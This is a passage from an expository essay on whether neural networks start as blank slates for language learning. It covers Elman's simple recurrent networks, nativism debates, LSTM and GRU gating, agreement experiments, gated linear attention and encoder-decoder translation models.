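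In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found no benefit from starting small. They trained simple recurrent networks on grammars similar to Elman's, and those that received the full mixture of sentences from the start did at least as well as those that started small. Limiting the network's memory gave no advantage either. When they made the sentences more realistic by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, the advantage of starting with the full mixture increased. Under these restrictions, a subject's identity helps to predict words inside the relative clause, so training encourages the network to retain it.

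Rohde and Plaut suggested that Elman's network may have failed on the full mixture because its initial random weights were too small. In the case Clark discusses, by contrast, a small network that must respond to either of two features but not both can get stuck if its starting weights are large, and reliably learns the task if they are small. A designer who starts with random weights must therefore still choose their range, and the suitable range depends on the task.

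The failure to replicate weakens the best-known example of a grammar that a network can learn only if its memory starts small and grows. Three years after Elman's original study, Bates and Elman still called the early limitation "crucial" for learning complex grammar. Rohde and Plaut's evidence suggests it was crucial at most for networks set up in a particular way. This finding does not support linguistic nativism, since a grammar that can be learned without a special schedule needs one fewer built-in constraint.

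### Who said that networks start blank

Some of the clearest statements that connectionists wanted a blank slate came from their critics. In a 1988 essay for *Artificial Intelligence*, a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, the mathematician Seymour Papert discussed a small network that had needed 2,232 training cycles to learn whether two inputs differed. He wrote that it sustained a vision of larger machines with "no innate disposition to acquire particular behaviors", and connected this vision with behaviourism and the tabula rasa. Papert, who had written *Perceptrons* (1969) with Marvin Minsky on the limits of single-layer networks, did not endorse the vision and thought the new enthusiasm went well beyond the results.

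In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990, reprinted in *AI Magazine* in 1991), Minsky accused connectionists of trying to build learners with "as little architectural structure as possible". He objected that even a seemingly neutral architecture includes an assumption about which things are similar, and the letter-string puzzle supports his objection.

The linguist Geoffrey Sampson was more sympathetic. In a 1987 review of other people's networks, which Ramsey and Stich quote, he wrote that the knowledge eventually stored in the weights is "derived entirely from the input". In a newspaper article that year, he described the system's own contribution as merely "passive, mechanical". Taken literally, this means the network has no bias at all, which is false because every learner that generalizes has some.

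The people who built the networks were more cautious about using them as evidence against nativism. Rumelhart and McClelland, in the same 1986 volumes as their past-tense network, wrote that such models were "clearly consistent with a rabidly nativist world view". Stephen Hanson and Judy Kegl, whose 1987 network learned to reproduce the grammatical categories of English sentences, did not think it counted against nativism. Ramsey and Stich credit Elman himself with convincing them that some networks need unusual architectures or considerable preliminary tuning before they learn well. All of these views date from 1990 or earlier, so they were not concessions to later criticism.

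Bates and Elman call it a common misconception that connectionists wanted to bring back the tabula rasa. They concede that many simulations begin with "something like a tabula rasa", meaning random weights among fully connected units. They consider this a useful simplifying assumption because it lets researchers find out how much structure a given kind of learning requires. In *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), Elman, Bates and four colleagues reject the blank slate outright and insist that every connectionist model has prior constraints. They also admit that connectionism had been read as a return to the blank slate, "usually by its critics, but sometimes by its proponents".

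Early connectionists often started with blank weights and presented this as a virtue, but it isn't fair to say that they generally believed their networks had no built-in structure. Baroni's remark that people treated networks as blank slates in the early debates is accurate if "people" includes opponents and reviewers, though it describes Elman, Rumelhart and McClelland poorly.

### Three ways to build something in

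*Rethinking Innateness* classifies claims about innateness by what is supposed to be innate. Each category has a counterpart in brains and in networks.

| Constraint | In a brain | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | fine-grained connections between cells in the cortex | values of the weights |
| Architectural: units | types of cell, firing thresholds, chemical signals | activation function, learning algorithm, learning rate |
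| Architectural: local | layers, density of cells, type of circuit | number of layers and units, presence of feedback |
| Architectural: global | pathways between regions and to the senses | separate subnetworks and the links between them |
| Chronotopic | timing of cell division, growth and pruning | order of the data, growth of the network, changing learning rates |

Chronotopic constraints concern time and place, and Elman's growing memory is an example. The authors rank the categories by how much information the genes would have to supply, with representational constraints at the top. They define knowledge as a pattern of connection strengths. On this definition, a child with an innate universal grammar would have to be born with particular connections already in place in the cortex. They call this view representational nativism and think it is rarely, if ever, tenable, but they accept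 architectural and chronotopic constraints.

In *What Does It Mean to Claim that Something Is 'Innate'?*, a reply to critics of the book, Karmiloff-Smith, Plunkett and colleagues (1998) say that a network with random weights "has no prior 'knowledge' at all". Its architecture can still bias it. They call a recurrent architecture "domain-relevant" because it suits sequences better than other material, but the network becomes specialized for a domain only by processing input from that domain.

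### Counting genes

Bates and colleagues begin their argument against innate wiring by claiming that genes could hardly control the connections in the human brain, because there are far fewer genes than connections. They put the number of connections at 10¹⁴ and the number of genes at about 10⁶. They add that at most 20 to 30% of genes help to build the nervous system, and that humans share about 98% of their genes with their nearest primate relatives.

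The figure of a million genes was far too high. Current estimates are around 20,000 protein-coding genes. This raises the number of connections per gene from 100 million to five billion, making the mismatch fifty times larger.

But the correction also shows that the number of genes is a poor measure of what a genome can specify. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about as many genes as a human, and its 302 nerve cells connect in nearly the same way in every animal. Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues themselves name it as a species with innately specified connections.

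The genome's length is a better measure of how much information it can hold than its number of genes. The genome has about three billion letters, each of which can take four values, so it can hold at most six billion bits. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections can take ten values, as Bates and colleagues assume, specifying them all independently would take about 330 trillion bits, or 55,000 times as much. The genome therefore cannot contain a list of the brain's connections.

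No linguist needs such a list, however, because universal grammar might take up a tiny part of the brain's wiring, and a short instruction can determine many connections if they follow a pattern. Bates and colleagues anticipate the first reply and turn to experiments on development. When surgeons redirected signals from an animal's eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that area developed a map of the visual field. Pieces of cortex moved to another area took on that area's functions. Infants with left-hemisphere injuries that would cause permanent language loss in an adult go on to acquire language within the normal range.

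The argument rests mostly on these findings, which show that much of the cortex does not have its final task fixed in advance. They are less decisive about grammar, because a trait can develop reliably without belonging to a particular piece of tissue. The philosopher Richard Samuels made this objection, proposing that innateness is a property of the organism, which develops the trait in all standard environments. Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues answer that this notion is too vague to be useful unless someone describes the path from genes to grammar. That demand is reasonable, but such a path could exist even if no one has described it yet.

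### Can an architecture carry a grammar?

After ruling out innate connections, Bates and colleagues ask whether innate architecture could supply a universal grammar. They think it probably could not, because gross features of wiring lack the "coding power" for anything so detailed. They add that nerve fibres grow by much the same rules across species. In one experiment, tissue from fetal pigs grew orderly connections in the brains of adult rats.

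The past-tense network, which learns to reverse a word as easily as to copy it, provides a simple test of the first reason. Suppose a designer removes every connection except the one from each input unit to the output unit for the same sounds, leaving 460 of the 211,600 connections. The network can still learn to copy a word, but no setting of the remaining weights would let it reverse one. The architecture therefore excludes a rule that no known language uses, even though the designer set no weights in advance.

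A defender could reply that choosing individual connections so precisely counts as representational. But detailed wiring can take little information to specify, as the short instruction "connect each unit to its own counterpart" shows. The reply also makes the boundary between the categories hard to find, because removing a connection has the same effect as fixing its weight at zero.

Clark argues that a conventional computer keeps its program and data separate from the machine that runs them, whereas a network's weights both store its knowledge and help process the input. Designers can therefore often get the same benefit in different ways. In one case, a single network failed to learn to work out the day of the week for a given date, but three linked subnetworks succeeded. Clark holds that carefully ordering the training data or setting some weights by hand can achieve the same sort of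 result. He concludes that an architecture with three parts may effectively contain the knowledge that the problem has three parts.

Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues defend the distinction as one between knowing something in advance and having the tools to discover it. They concede that it blurs in one case, where the connections and learning algorithm drive random weights to the same final values whatever the input. Experience would then merely trigger a result that the design had already determined. But they say nobody has found a cortical system for higher cognition that works this way.

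Their empirical claim may be right, but the general inference fails. An architecture can exclude rules without containing the grammar of English, and universal grammar, as linguists describe it, consists largely of such exclusions. Neither the gene count nor the pig tissue settles whether the brain's actual architecture excludes the rules that human languages avoid.

### Knowledge in the designer's choices

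In 1992 David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist who also worked in San Diego, argued that results like Elman's do not prove that the input contains enough information to learn a grammar by induction alone, even if a network learns to judge which sentences are grammatical. His reason was that designers build networks on assumptions about the function they want them to learn, so a network's success depends partly on what the designer knew.

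A network that learned to predict which side of a balance scale would go down shows how this can happen. McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, tried to build as little structure as possible into its inputs. Each amount of weight had its own unit, as did each distance from the centre, and nothing in the encoding indicated that four is more than three. But two hidden units received only the weights on the scale, and two others received only the distances. McClelland and Jenkins say that this separation "turns out to be critical". Because the wiring already separated weight from distance, the network did not have to discover that these were the two things to consider.

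Elman gave his network comparable help. In the simulations of word classes and agreement, he supplied each word as a separate unit, whereas a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. He also chose the number of hidden units, the next-word prediction task and the artificial language. His experiment with unspaced letters reduces the concern about supplying words, but no single network handled every step from sound to agreement.

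Others had more bluntly accused experimenters of sneaking the solution into the weights or the input. Bates and Elman reply that nobody sets the weights by hand, and that networks often reach a different solution from the one an experimenter has tried to make obvious. This answers the accusation of cheating but not Kirsh's objection, since a designer can make a problem easier without knowing what solution the network will find.

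Nativists have often cited E. Mark Gold's 1967 proof that no learner can identify every grammar in certain broad classes from examples of correct sentences alone. Bates and colleagues present Elman's network as evidence against applying this result to every kind of learner, since the network learned from correct sentences only and recovered from its errors by predicting each next word and comparing the prediction with the actual word. But Gold's theorem concerns learners that must succeed on every language in a class, and Elman's network had to approximate just one. A learner with a suitable bias can do that without conflicting with the theorem, and Kirsh's objection is that the designer may have supplied the bias.

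How much this helps linguistic nativism depends on what kind of knowledge the designer put in. Kirsh proposed calling a model language-specific if it refers transparently to facts about language rather than about some more general mathematical domain. By this standard, the context units are general, since they would work equally well for any sequence. Dividing the input into words is closer to being language-specific. Kirsh's objection therefore refutes the claim that the input was sufficient by itself, but general biases and word-sized inputs may still be enough.

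### Rules for words never seen

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the network had the wrong kind of bias. In a 1998 paper he considered a network trained on sentences such as *a rose is a rose* and *a lily is a lily*. After hearing such sentences, people expect *blicket* to follow *a blicket is a*, even though the word is new to them, but a simple recurrent network with one unit per word does not predict it.

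The reason is that the input unit for *blicket* is always off during training, so its outgoing weights never change from their random starting values. The output unit for *blicket* should also always be off, so every error on it pushes its weights towards keeping it off. Learning to predict *rose* adjusts the connections to the output unit for *rose* but does not help turn on the one for *blicket*. The network has learned a separate association for each flower, and nothing in its design makes it apply the same pattern to all words. Pinker and Prince had made a similar criticism of the past-tense network, which could not represent "any stem".

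Elman's 1990 work showed that a trained recurrent network could use the surrounding words to place a new word in the right class. After training, he replaced *man* in the test sentences with a new word, *zog*, and found that the average hidden values for *zog* resembled those for *man*. But producing *zog* as the next word is harder than recognizing that it behaves like a noun for a person, because the network would have to activate an output unit that training had only ever switched off.

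In a 1998 reply to Marcus, Elman showed that a network could predict a familiar noun in a grammatical role where it had never appeared during training. If *boy* is used like other human nouns in other contexts, the network predicts it in the new role as well. Marcus could accept this result because his claim concerned items that were entirely absent from training, and the output unit for *boy* had been active in other training sentences.

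Marcus and his colleagues tested seven-month-old infants. For two minutes the infants heard three-syllable sequences that followed one pattern, such as *ga ti ga* or *ga ti ti*. They then heard sequences of new syllables, such as *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*. Nearly all the infants looked longer towards the source of the unfamiliar pattern. Marcus concluded that infants learn rules with variables, such as "the third item is the same as the first", which apply to any syllable.

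Connectionists responded with networks that reproduced the result. Some described syllables by phonetic features, so that a new syllable would share units with old ones. Marcus had foreseen this and, in a further experiment, chose syllables whose simple features would not reveal the pattern. Mark Seidenberg and Elman instead first trained a network to indicate whether each syllable was the same as the one before, and it then distinguished the patterns in new syllables. Marcus objected that the training signal had supplied the notion of sameness that the network was supposed to discover. Seidenberg and Elman could answer that infants have heard repeated sounds for months before the experiment, but infants, unlike the network, are not given the correct answer each time.

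Marcus's explanation of the failure is sound for networks with one unit per word, because it follows from the learning procedure. It does not show that every network must fail, since a different way of encoding words, or a mechanism that copies any item regardless of its identity, would change what is easy to learn. Nor does it show that infants have a rule specific to language, since tones and shapes can also be the same or different. Still, Elman's design has a strong bias toward learning specific facts, so when the training sentences fit both the rule "repeat the noun" and a list of facts about particular flowers, the network learns the list instead of the rule.

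## Gated networks: a built-in preference for keeping information

Marcus's criticism concerned words a network had never seen. Simple recurrent networks also struggled with familiar words too far back in the sentence. Elman's training procedure did not trace errors back through earlier steps. Even when a procedure does, the error signal usually shrinks so much on the way that it barely affects how the network handles distant words. Gates, one of the three built-in structures on Baroni's list, became the standard solution.

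### Why error signals vanish

The training procedure traces an error back by calculating how much a small change in an early hidden value would have changed the output. In a network with one hidden unit, each step multiplies that change by the context weight times the slope of the curve σ. The slope never exceeds 1/4, so with a context weight of 1, at most a quarter of the change remains after each step and less than a millionth after ten. The correction that reaches the early step shrinks by the same factor.

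A larger weight can preserve the information without preserving the error signal. Suppose the context weight is 10 and the constant is −5. With no further input, the unit settles at about 0.99 if it starts high and at about 0.01 if it starts low, so it can store a yes or a no indefinitely. But the curve is almost flat at both values, with a slope of about 0.007. Multiplying that by the weight of 10 gives 0.07, so the error signal loses 93% of its strength at every step. This makes it hard for training to teach the unit to store information. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, describe this as a general dilemma, in which stability in a recurrent network comes with an exponentially decaying learning signal.

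If the factor per step exceeds 1, the signal explodes instead. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to less than 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) proposed scaling down any signal that grew too large and adding a soft constraint to training to counter vanishing signals. The more common remedy for vanishing signals was to change the architecture.

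### The memory cell and its gates

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997. Each of its units has a memory cell c as well as a hidden value h. In its now usual form, the network computes

iₜ = σ(Wⁱxₜ + Uⁱhₜ₋₁ + bⁱ)

fₜ = σ(Wᶠxₜ + Uᶠhₜ₋₁ + bᶠ)

oₜ = σ(Wᵒxₜ + Uᵒhₜ₋₁ + bᵒ)

c̃ₜ = tanh(Wᶜxₜ + Uᶜhₜ₋₁ + bᶜ)

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜc̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ).

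The raised letters are labels, not powers, and tanh is a curve like σ but runs from −1 to 1. The candidate c̃ is new content for the cell. The input gate i controls how much of it enters, the forget gate f controls how much of the old content stays, and the output gate o controls how much of the cell's content reaches the rest of the network. The cell doesn't change when f is 1 and i is 0, and the candidate completely replaces the old content when f is 0 and i is 1.

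If a cell's input gate stays shut and its forget gate is 0.9 at every step, the cell retains 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its value after 20 steps. With a forget gate of 0.99, it retains about 82%. The error signal passed back along the cell shrinks by the same factors, because the cell's content doesn't go through an activation function between steps. Training can therefore reinforce the weights that stored useful information 20 words earlier.

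The 1997 design had no forget gate. As *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains, each cell connected to itself with a fixed weight of 1. Information therefore persisted unless the network learned to overwrite it. Felix Gers and colleagues added the forget gate in 1999, which made persistence depend on the gate's value. If all the weights and constants start at 0, the forget gate starts at 0.5 and less than a millionth of the content survives 20 steps. A starting constant bᶠ of 1 raises the surviving share to 0.2%, and 2 raises it to 8%.

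An LSTM is biased towards keeping information in the sense that it can easily learn to do so. To keep any value, it only needs to hold the forget gate near 1 and the input gate near 0, whereas a simple recurrent network has to recompute the value at every step. But an untrained LSTM has a strong tendency to keep information only if the designer sets the forget gates to start near 1.

In 2014 Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced a simpler relative, the gated recurrent unit or GRU. It has no separate cell, and a single gate z controls both keeping and adding:

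h̃ₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + U(rₜhₜ₋₁) + b)

hₜ = zₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ)h̃ₜ.

The other gate, r, controls how much of the previous state goes into the candidate h̃. A GRU that keeps 90% of its old value must take the remaining 10% from the candidate, while an LSTM can set the two amounts independently.

### Deriving gates from stretched time

Designers had arrived at gates by engineering, but Tallec and Ollivier showed that a simple form of gate follows from a requirement about time. A network that can process a sequence should also be able to process it when it arrives more slowly or at a varying speed. Simple recurrent networks don't meet this requirement, and putting a few blanks between the items of a sequence can make an easy task impossible for them to learn.

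The derivation starts from a simple recurrent network,

hₜ₊₁ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ + b),

which Tallec and Ollivier treat as a step-by-step approximation of a continuous process. In that process, h changes at the rate tanh(Wx + Uh + b) − h. If the input arrives at α times its normal speed, h must also change α times as fast. Converting this back into steps gives

hₜ₊₁ = α tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ + b) + (1 − α)hₜ.

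The original network has no α, so this equation describes a larger class, called leaky networks. If the input arrives ten times more slowly, α is 0.1, and each step keeps 90% of the old state.

When the speed varies, the network needs a value gₜ that changes from step to step instead of a fixed α. It has to estimate gₜ from the input because it isn't given the speed. Replacing α with gₜ yields a gated network in which gₜ is the input gate and 1 − gₜ is the forget gate. Time never runs backwards, so gₜ must be positive, and it must stay below about 1 for the step-by-step approximation to hold. These limits make σ a natural choice of curve. Because of the upper limit, the network can handle a stretched sequence, but not one so compressed that important changes happen between steps.

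*Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) restates the argument and concludes that the requirement yields exactly the class of gated recurrent networks. The derivation does yield networks in which a single gate controls both how much old information is kept and how much new information is added, but it does not yield the LSTM's output gate or its independent input and forget gates.

Tallec and Ollivier tested the idea by training networks to output the previous character of a random sequence, a task that is trivial at normal speed. They then stretched the sequences by repeating each character a fixed or random number of times. Gated networks were perfect in both cases, while leaky networks were perfect only when the number was fixed. Simple recurrent networks fell well behind once the stretching was moderate. But the gated networks had not learned to handle every speed, since after training with up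 to 50 repetitions, their accuracy fell to around 75% on sequences stretched about ten times further.

The derivation also suggests how to initialize the gates. A cell with a forget gate of 1 − 1/T retains information for roughly T steps, and setting the constant bᶠ to log(T − 1) produces that value when the other terms average to zero. The constant is about 2.2 for T = 10, which gives a gate of 0.9, and about 4.6 for T = 100, which gives a gate of 0.99. Tallec and Ollivier propose choosing the longest span likely to matter, T_max, then drawing a random number between 1 and T_max − 1 for each unit and setting bᶠ to its logarithm and bⁱ to minus that, so that the units start with different memory spans. By the same formula, the usual constants of 1 and 2 correspond to spans of only about four and eight steps.

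A designer who follows this rule has to know roughly how far apart related items are. The starting constants carry this information about the data, so the network isn't literally blank, although the constants contain no information about grammar. The benefit was large in artificial tasks. LSTMs learned to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 750 about seven times faster than with a constant of 1. On Wikipedia text, the compression rate improved only from 1.38 to 1.37. Tallec and Ollivier suspect that nearby characters matter most there, so a longer starting memory adds little. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) extends the approach to trained networks, adjusting them to data with a different time scale.

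### Counting with a memory cell

The independent gates that the derivation leaves out affect what a network can compute. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that an LSTM can use a cell as a counter. When the input and forget gates are both 1, the cell keeps its content and adds the candidate value, which can be 1 to count up or −1 to count down.

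A GRU cannot count this way. Its new value is a weighted average of the old value and a candidate between −1 and 1, so the result stays in that range. In principle it could count in ever smaller fractions, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so it would soon run out of distinct fractions. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that GRUs with finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. An LSTM's counter has a limit too, but with standard 32-bit floating-point numbers it can count by ones to about 16 million.

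Weiss and colleagues trained small LSTM and GRU networks to recognize strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's. The training strings had up to 100 of each letter. The LSTM gave correct answers up to n = 256. The GRU began to accept strings with one extra b once n exceeded 38, and it rejected correct strings once n exceeded 198. On 1,000 new strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%.

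The LSTM eventually failed because its gates never quite reached 0 or 1. If each a adds 0.99 to the counter and each b subtracts 0.98, a correct string with 100 of each letter leaves the counter at 1 instead of 0. Still, the value in one LSTM cell rose through the a's and fell through the b's, while the GRU's values showed no clear counter.

Gates are neither necessary nor sufficient for counting. A simple recurrent network can also count if its activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged, though such networks are hard to train because their error signals explode. An LSTM loses the ability to count if its input gate is tied to its forget gate, so that i is always 1 − f. The network that Tallec and Ollivier derived has tied gates, so it cannot count in this way either.

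Counting would not be enough for grammar either. Weiss and colleagues note that machines with counters cannot recognize palindromes such as *abba*, which require a memory for the order of the letters. Sentences with several unfinished clauses pose a similar problem, because a counter can record how many clauses are open but not which of their subjects were plural.

### Agreement in nonsense sentences

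In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) tested whether LSTMs learn grammatical agreement from ordinary text. They trained language models on Wikipedia in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, using about 80 million words per language. The title alludes to Chomsky's *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, a grammatical but meaningless sentence.

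A network might choose *bark* over *barks* after *dogs in the neighbourhood* because it has learned that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To rule this out, Gulordava and colleagues took real sentences in which at least three words separated two agreeing words, and replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words with random words of the same grammatical form. One result begins *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*. The network passed if it gave the correct form, *finds*, a higher probability than *find*. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, with the last column for LSTMs that were given only five words at a time.

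| Language | Real sentences | Nonsense sentences | Nonsense, five-word window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 78.0 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 58.2 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 85.7 |

Always picking the form that was more common in the training text gave the right answer for 42% to 63% of the nonsense sentences, so the networks had learned something more general about agreement. But the five-word window lowered accuracy by only about three points in Hebrew and Russian, so much of the success there did not depend on a long memory. The drop was largest in English, but the English test set contained only 41 real sentences.

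Native speakers of Italian took the same test online. They chose correctly in 94.5% of the real sentences and 88.4% of the nonsense ones, about three points more than the networks in each case. People and networks tended to have trouble with the same sentences.

Gulordava and colleagues tentatively conclude that text contains enough information to trigger some syntactic learning in a system without "an explicit prior bias in favour of syntactic structures". The LSTM has no such explicit bias, since its equations contain no terms for phrases. But the LSTMs did better than the simple recurrent networks that Gulordava and colleagues also trained, which suggests that gates helped. The result therefore doesn't show that text is sufficient whatever the architecture.

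Gates alone did not guarantee success, however. In 2016 Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg found that an LSTM trained only to predict words did poorly on English agreement when other nouns came between the subject and the verb. Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM did far better on the same test set, and they attribute the improvement to careful tuning.

### Two units out of 1,300

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) investigated how the English network did this by switching off each of its 1,300 units in turn and testing agreement in sentences such as *the boys near the car greet the guy*. Only two units were crucial. Without one of them, accuracy for plural subjects followed by a singular noun fell from 92% to 48%, which is about chance. Accuracy for singular subjects followed by a plural noun fell from 87%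 to 54% without the other. Accuracy also fell, from about 99% to about 80%, when only two adverbs separated the subject from its verb, as in *the boy openly and deliberately greets the guy*. Simpler sentences, such as *the boy greets the guy*, were largely unaffected because the network could rely on other units that recorded the number of the latest noun.

The gates of the two crucial units behaved much as a designer would have wanted. The input gate opened at the subject to let its number into the cell, then closed almost completely so that the number of *car* could not overwrite that of *boys*. The forget gate stayed near 1 until the verb. A third unit was active from the subject to its verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb came between them. Its connections pushed the forget gates of the two number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. The network had therefore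 learned to store the number for as long as the structure of the sentence required, rather than for a fixed number of words.

In a follow-up paper, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues trained 19 new Italian networks that differed from an existing one only in their random starting weights. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit worked the same way. On average, switching off the two most important units reduced accuracy for plural subjects to chance. The starting weights thus had little influence on the kind of solution the networks found, which makes it more likely that the solution came from the architecture and the training text.

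With so few units for the task, the networks should be unable to track two distant subjects at once. Lakretz and colleagues tested this prediction with Italian versions of sentences like *The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters*. The network has to store whether *boy* is singular or plural until it reaches *knows*, and meanwhile do the same for *farmer* until it reaches *watches*. When the two subjects differed in number, the network usually chose the right form for the outer verb but got the inner verb wrong more than half the time. Italian students also found the inner verb harder but stayed above chance. The network was trained on more words than children hear in their first three years, so a shortage of text is not an obvious explanation for its errors.

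The gates explain how the network stores the subject's grammatical number once it has found the subject, but the network had to learn from text what a subject is and when to release the information. Its failure on nested sentences suggests that it had not learned a rule that applies at any depth, as the rules of universal grammar do. Switching off units shows what a trained network relies on, but not whether a network without gates could have learned another method.

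Baroni co-authored all three agreement studies. The 2020 paper describes language models as commonly starting from a "tabula rasa". If the phrase refers only to the models' starting weights, it is compatible with his view that such networks are not blank slates.

### Gates in current models

Most large language models of the 2020s use attention instead of an LSTM's recurrence. Attention compares each new word with all the earlier ones, so long texts require a lot of computation. Designers have therefore returned to recurrent layers with a fixed-size memory, and most of these have gates.

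Selective state-space models start from a continuous equation for the memory and convert it into steps whose size depends on the input. According to *PerfMamba* (2025), a large step reduces the influence of the past and a small one preserves it. *Mamba* (2023) proves that in the simplest case this mechanism is the classical gate of recurrent networks, and cites Tallec and Ollivier for the connection between gates and continuous time.

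Other designs store information in a matrix S. For each word, the network computes a key k, which serves as a label, and a value v, which is the content to store under it. The simplest version adds each new pair to the matrix and never erases anything, so the pairs eventually blur together. A network called DeltaNet reduces the blurring by looking up what the matrix already holds under the current key and partly replacing it. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a forget gate α:

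Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ.

Here β controls how much of the key's old content the new value replaces, and I is the identity matrix. Setting α to 1 gives DeltaNet again. Unlike an LSTM's gates, α depends only on the current input, not on the previous hidden state, so training can process many positions in parallel.

Yang and colleagues trained both networks under the same conditions, each with 1.3 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Perplexity measures how poorly a network predicts text, so lower is better. The last two rows of the table give the percentage of cases in which the network retrieved a fact hidden in a long text.

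| Test | DeltaNet, no forget gate | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 17.71 | 16.42 |
| Average accuracy on common-sense tests | 52.1% | 55.3% |
| Fact in about 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Fact in about 4,000 tokens of real essays | 18.6% | 92.2% |

The gate made retrieval slightly worse when the filler was repetitive and there was little else to store. It helped greatly in real essays because it cleared out irrelevant material that would otherwise have filled the memory. The original LSTM cell also kept everything, and the forget gate was added two years later. In both designs, the preference for keeping information comes from a memory that carries its content forward, and the forget gate lets the network relax that preference.

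The comparison is a good measure of what the gate contributes to prediction and retrieval. It doesn't show whether the gate changes which grammatical rule a network learns, because the training text wasn't designed to be ambiguous between two rules.

Later designs have finer gates. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives each row of the matrix its own forget gate, much as Tallec and Ollivier gave each unit its own time scale. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes a very large model that uses it in three of every four attention layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention raised mathematics scores by about two to six percentage points. Another variant, which *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) compares with the others, has separate gates for erasing and writing, similar to the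 LSTM's separate gates for forgetting and adding.

Some transformers, which rely on attention, now also have gates, but these gates do not necessarily favour keeping information. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed a gate after the attention step, where it filters the result instead of controlling a stored memory. In a model with 15 billion weights, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Using the same number of extra weights for more attention lowered it only to 5.95, so the added size alone does not explain the improvement.

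Ordinary attention can reach a distant word as directly as a recent one. The *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) adds an LSTM-style forget gate that reduces the weight of earlier words in attention, giving the transformer a preference for recent words. In recurrent networks, gates helped to overcome that preference.

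## Encoder-decoder networks: separating reading from writing

The gated networks in the agreement studies predicted the next word of the text they were reading, so their input and output came from a single sequence. Translating a sentence or forming a past tense involves two sequences, which may differ in length and order. The 1986 past-tense network avoided this problem by representing every verb with a fixed set of 460 on-off units. The encoder-decoder design, also on Baroni's list of structures, gives each sequence its own network.

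### One network reads and another writes

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, joined two recurrent networks. The encoder reads the input one word at a time, and its hidden state after the last word serves as a summary, c, of the whole phrase. The decoder then writes the output one word at a time:

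hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁, c)

P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, c) = g(hₜ, yₜ₋₁, c).

Here yₜ₋₁ is the word the decoder has just written, f is a gated recurrent step, and g gives each possible next word a probability. Training adjusts both networks together to make the correct output more probable. The error signal passes from the decoder through c into the encoder, so nobody has to specify what the summary should contain.

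Cho and colleagues got no meaningful results from this design without the gates described in the previous section. They used the network only to score pairs of English and French phrases for an existing translation system. This raised the system's score from 33.30 to 33.87 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) translated whole sentences with two four-layer LSTMs, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder's final state, a list of 8,000 numbers, became the decoder's starting state. The decoder stopped when it produced an end-of-sentence marker, so the translation could be longer or shorter than the original.

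This division assumes that reading finishes before writing starts, and that a fixed-size summary can carry everything the decoder needs, whether the sentence has three words or fifty. But the designer doesn't have to assume that the first word of the translation corresponds to the first word of the original. Nothing in either half refers to grammar. Sutskever and colleagues gave two practical reasons for using two LSTMs instead of one. The extra weights added almost no computation, and separate networks made it natural to train on several language pairs at once.

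### Reading the sentence backwards

The order in which the encoder read the words greatly affected the results, even though Sutskever and colleagues described their method as making minimal assumptions about the structure of sequences. Reversing every English sentence but not the French ones raised a single network's BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6 and lowered its perplexity from 5.8 to 4.7. An ensemble of five networks using reversed English sentences reached a BLEU score of 34.8, against 33.3 for a conventional phrase-based system.

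Suppose the words a, b, c translate as α, β, γ. Read in the normal order, each word is three steps away from its translation. If the encoder reads c, b, a instead, the distance is one step for a, three for b and five for c, so the average is still three. In a 20-word sentence, reversing the order changes the distance from 20 steps for every word to between 1 and 39 steps. Sutskever and colleagues had no complete explanation for the improvement, but they suspected that the close pairs made it easier for training to get started. The reversed networks did much better on long sentences, although the researchers had expected the later parts of translations to suffer.

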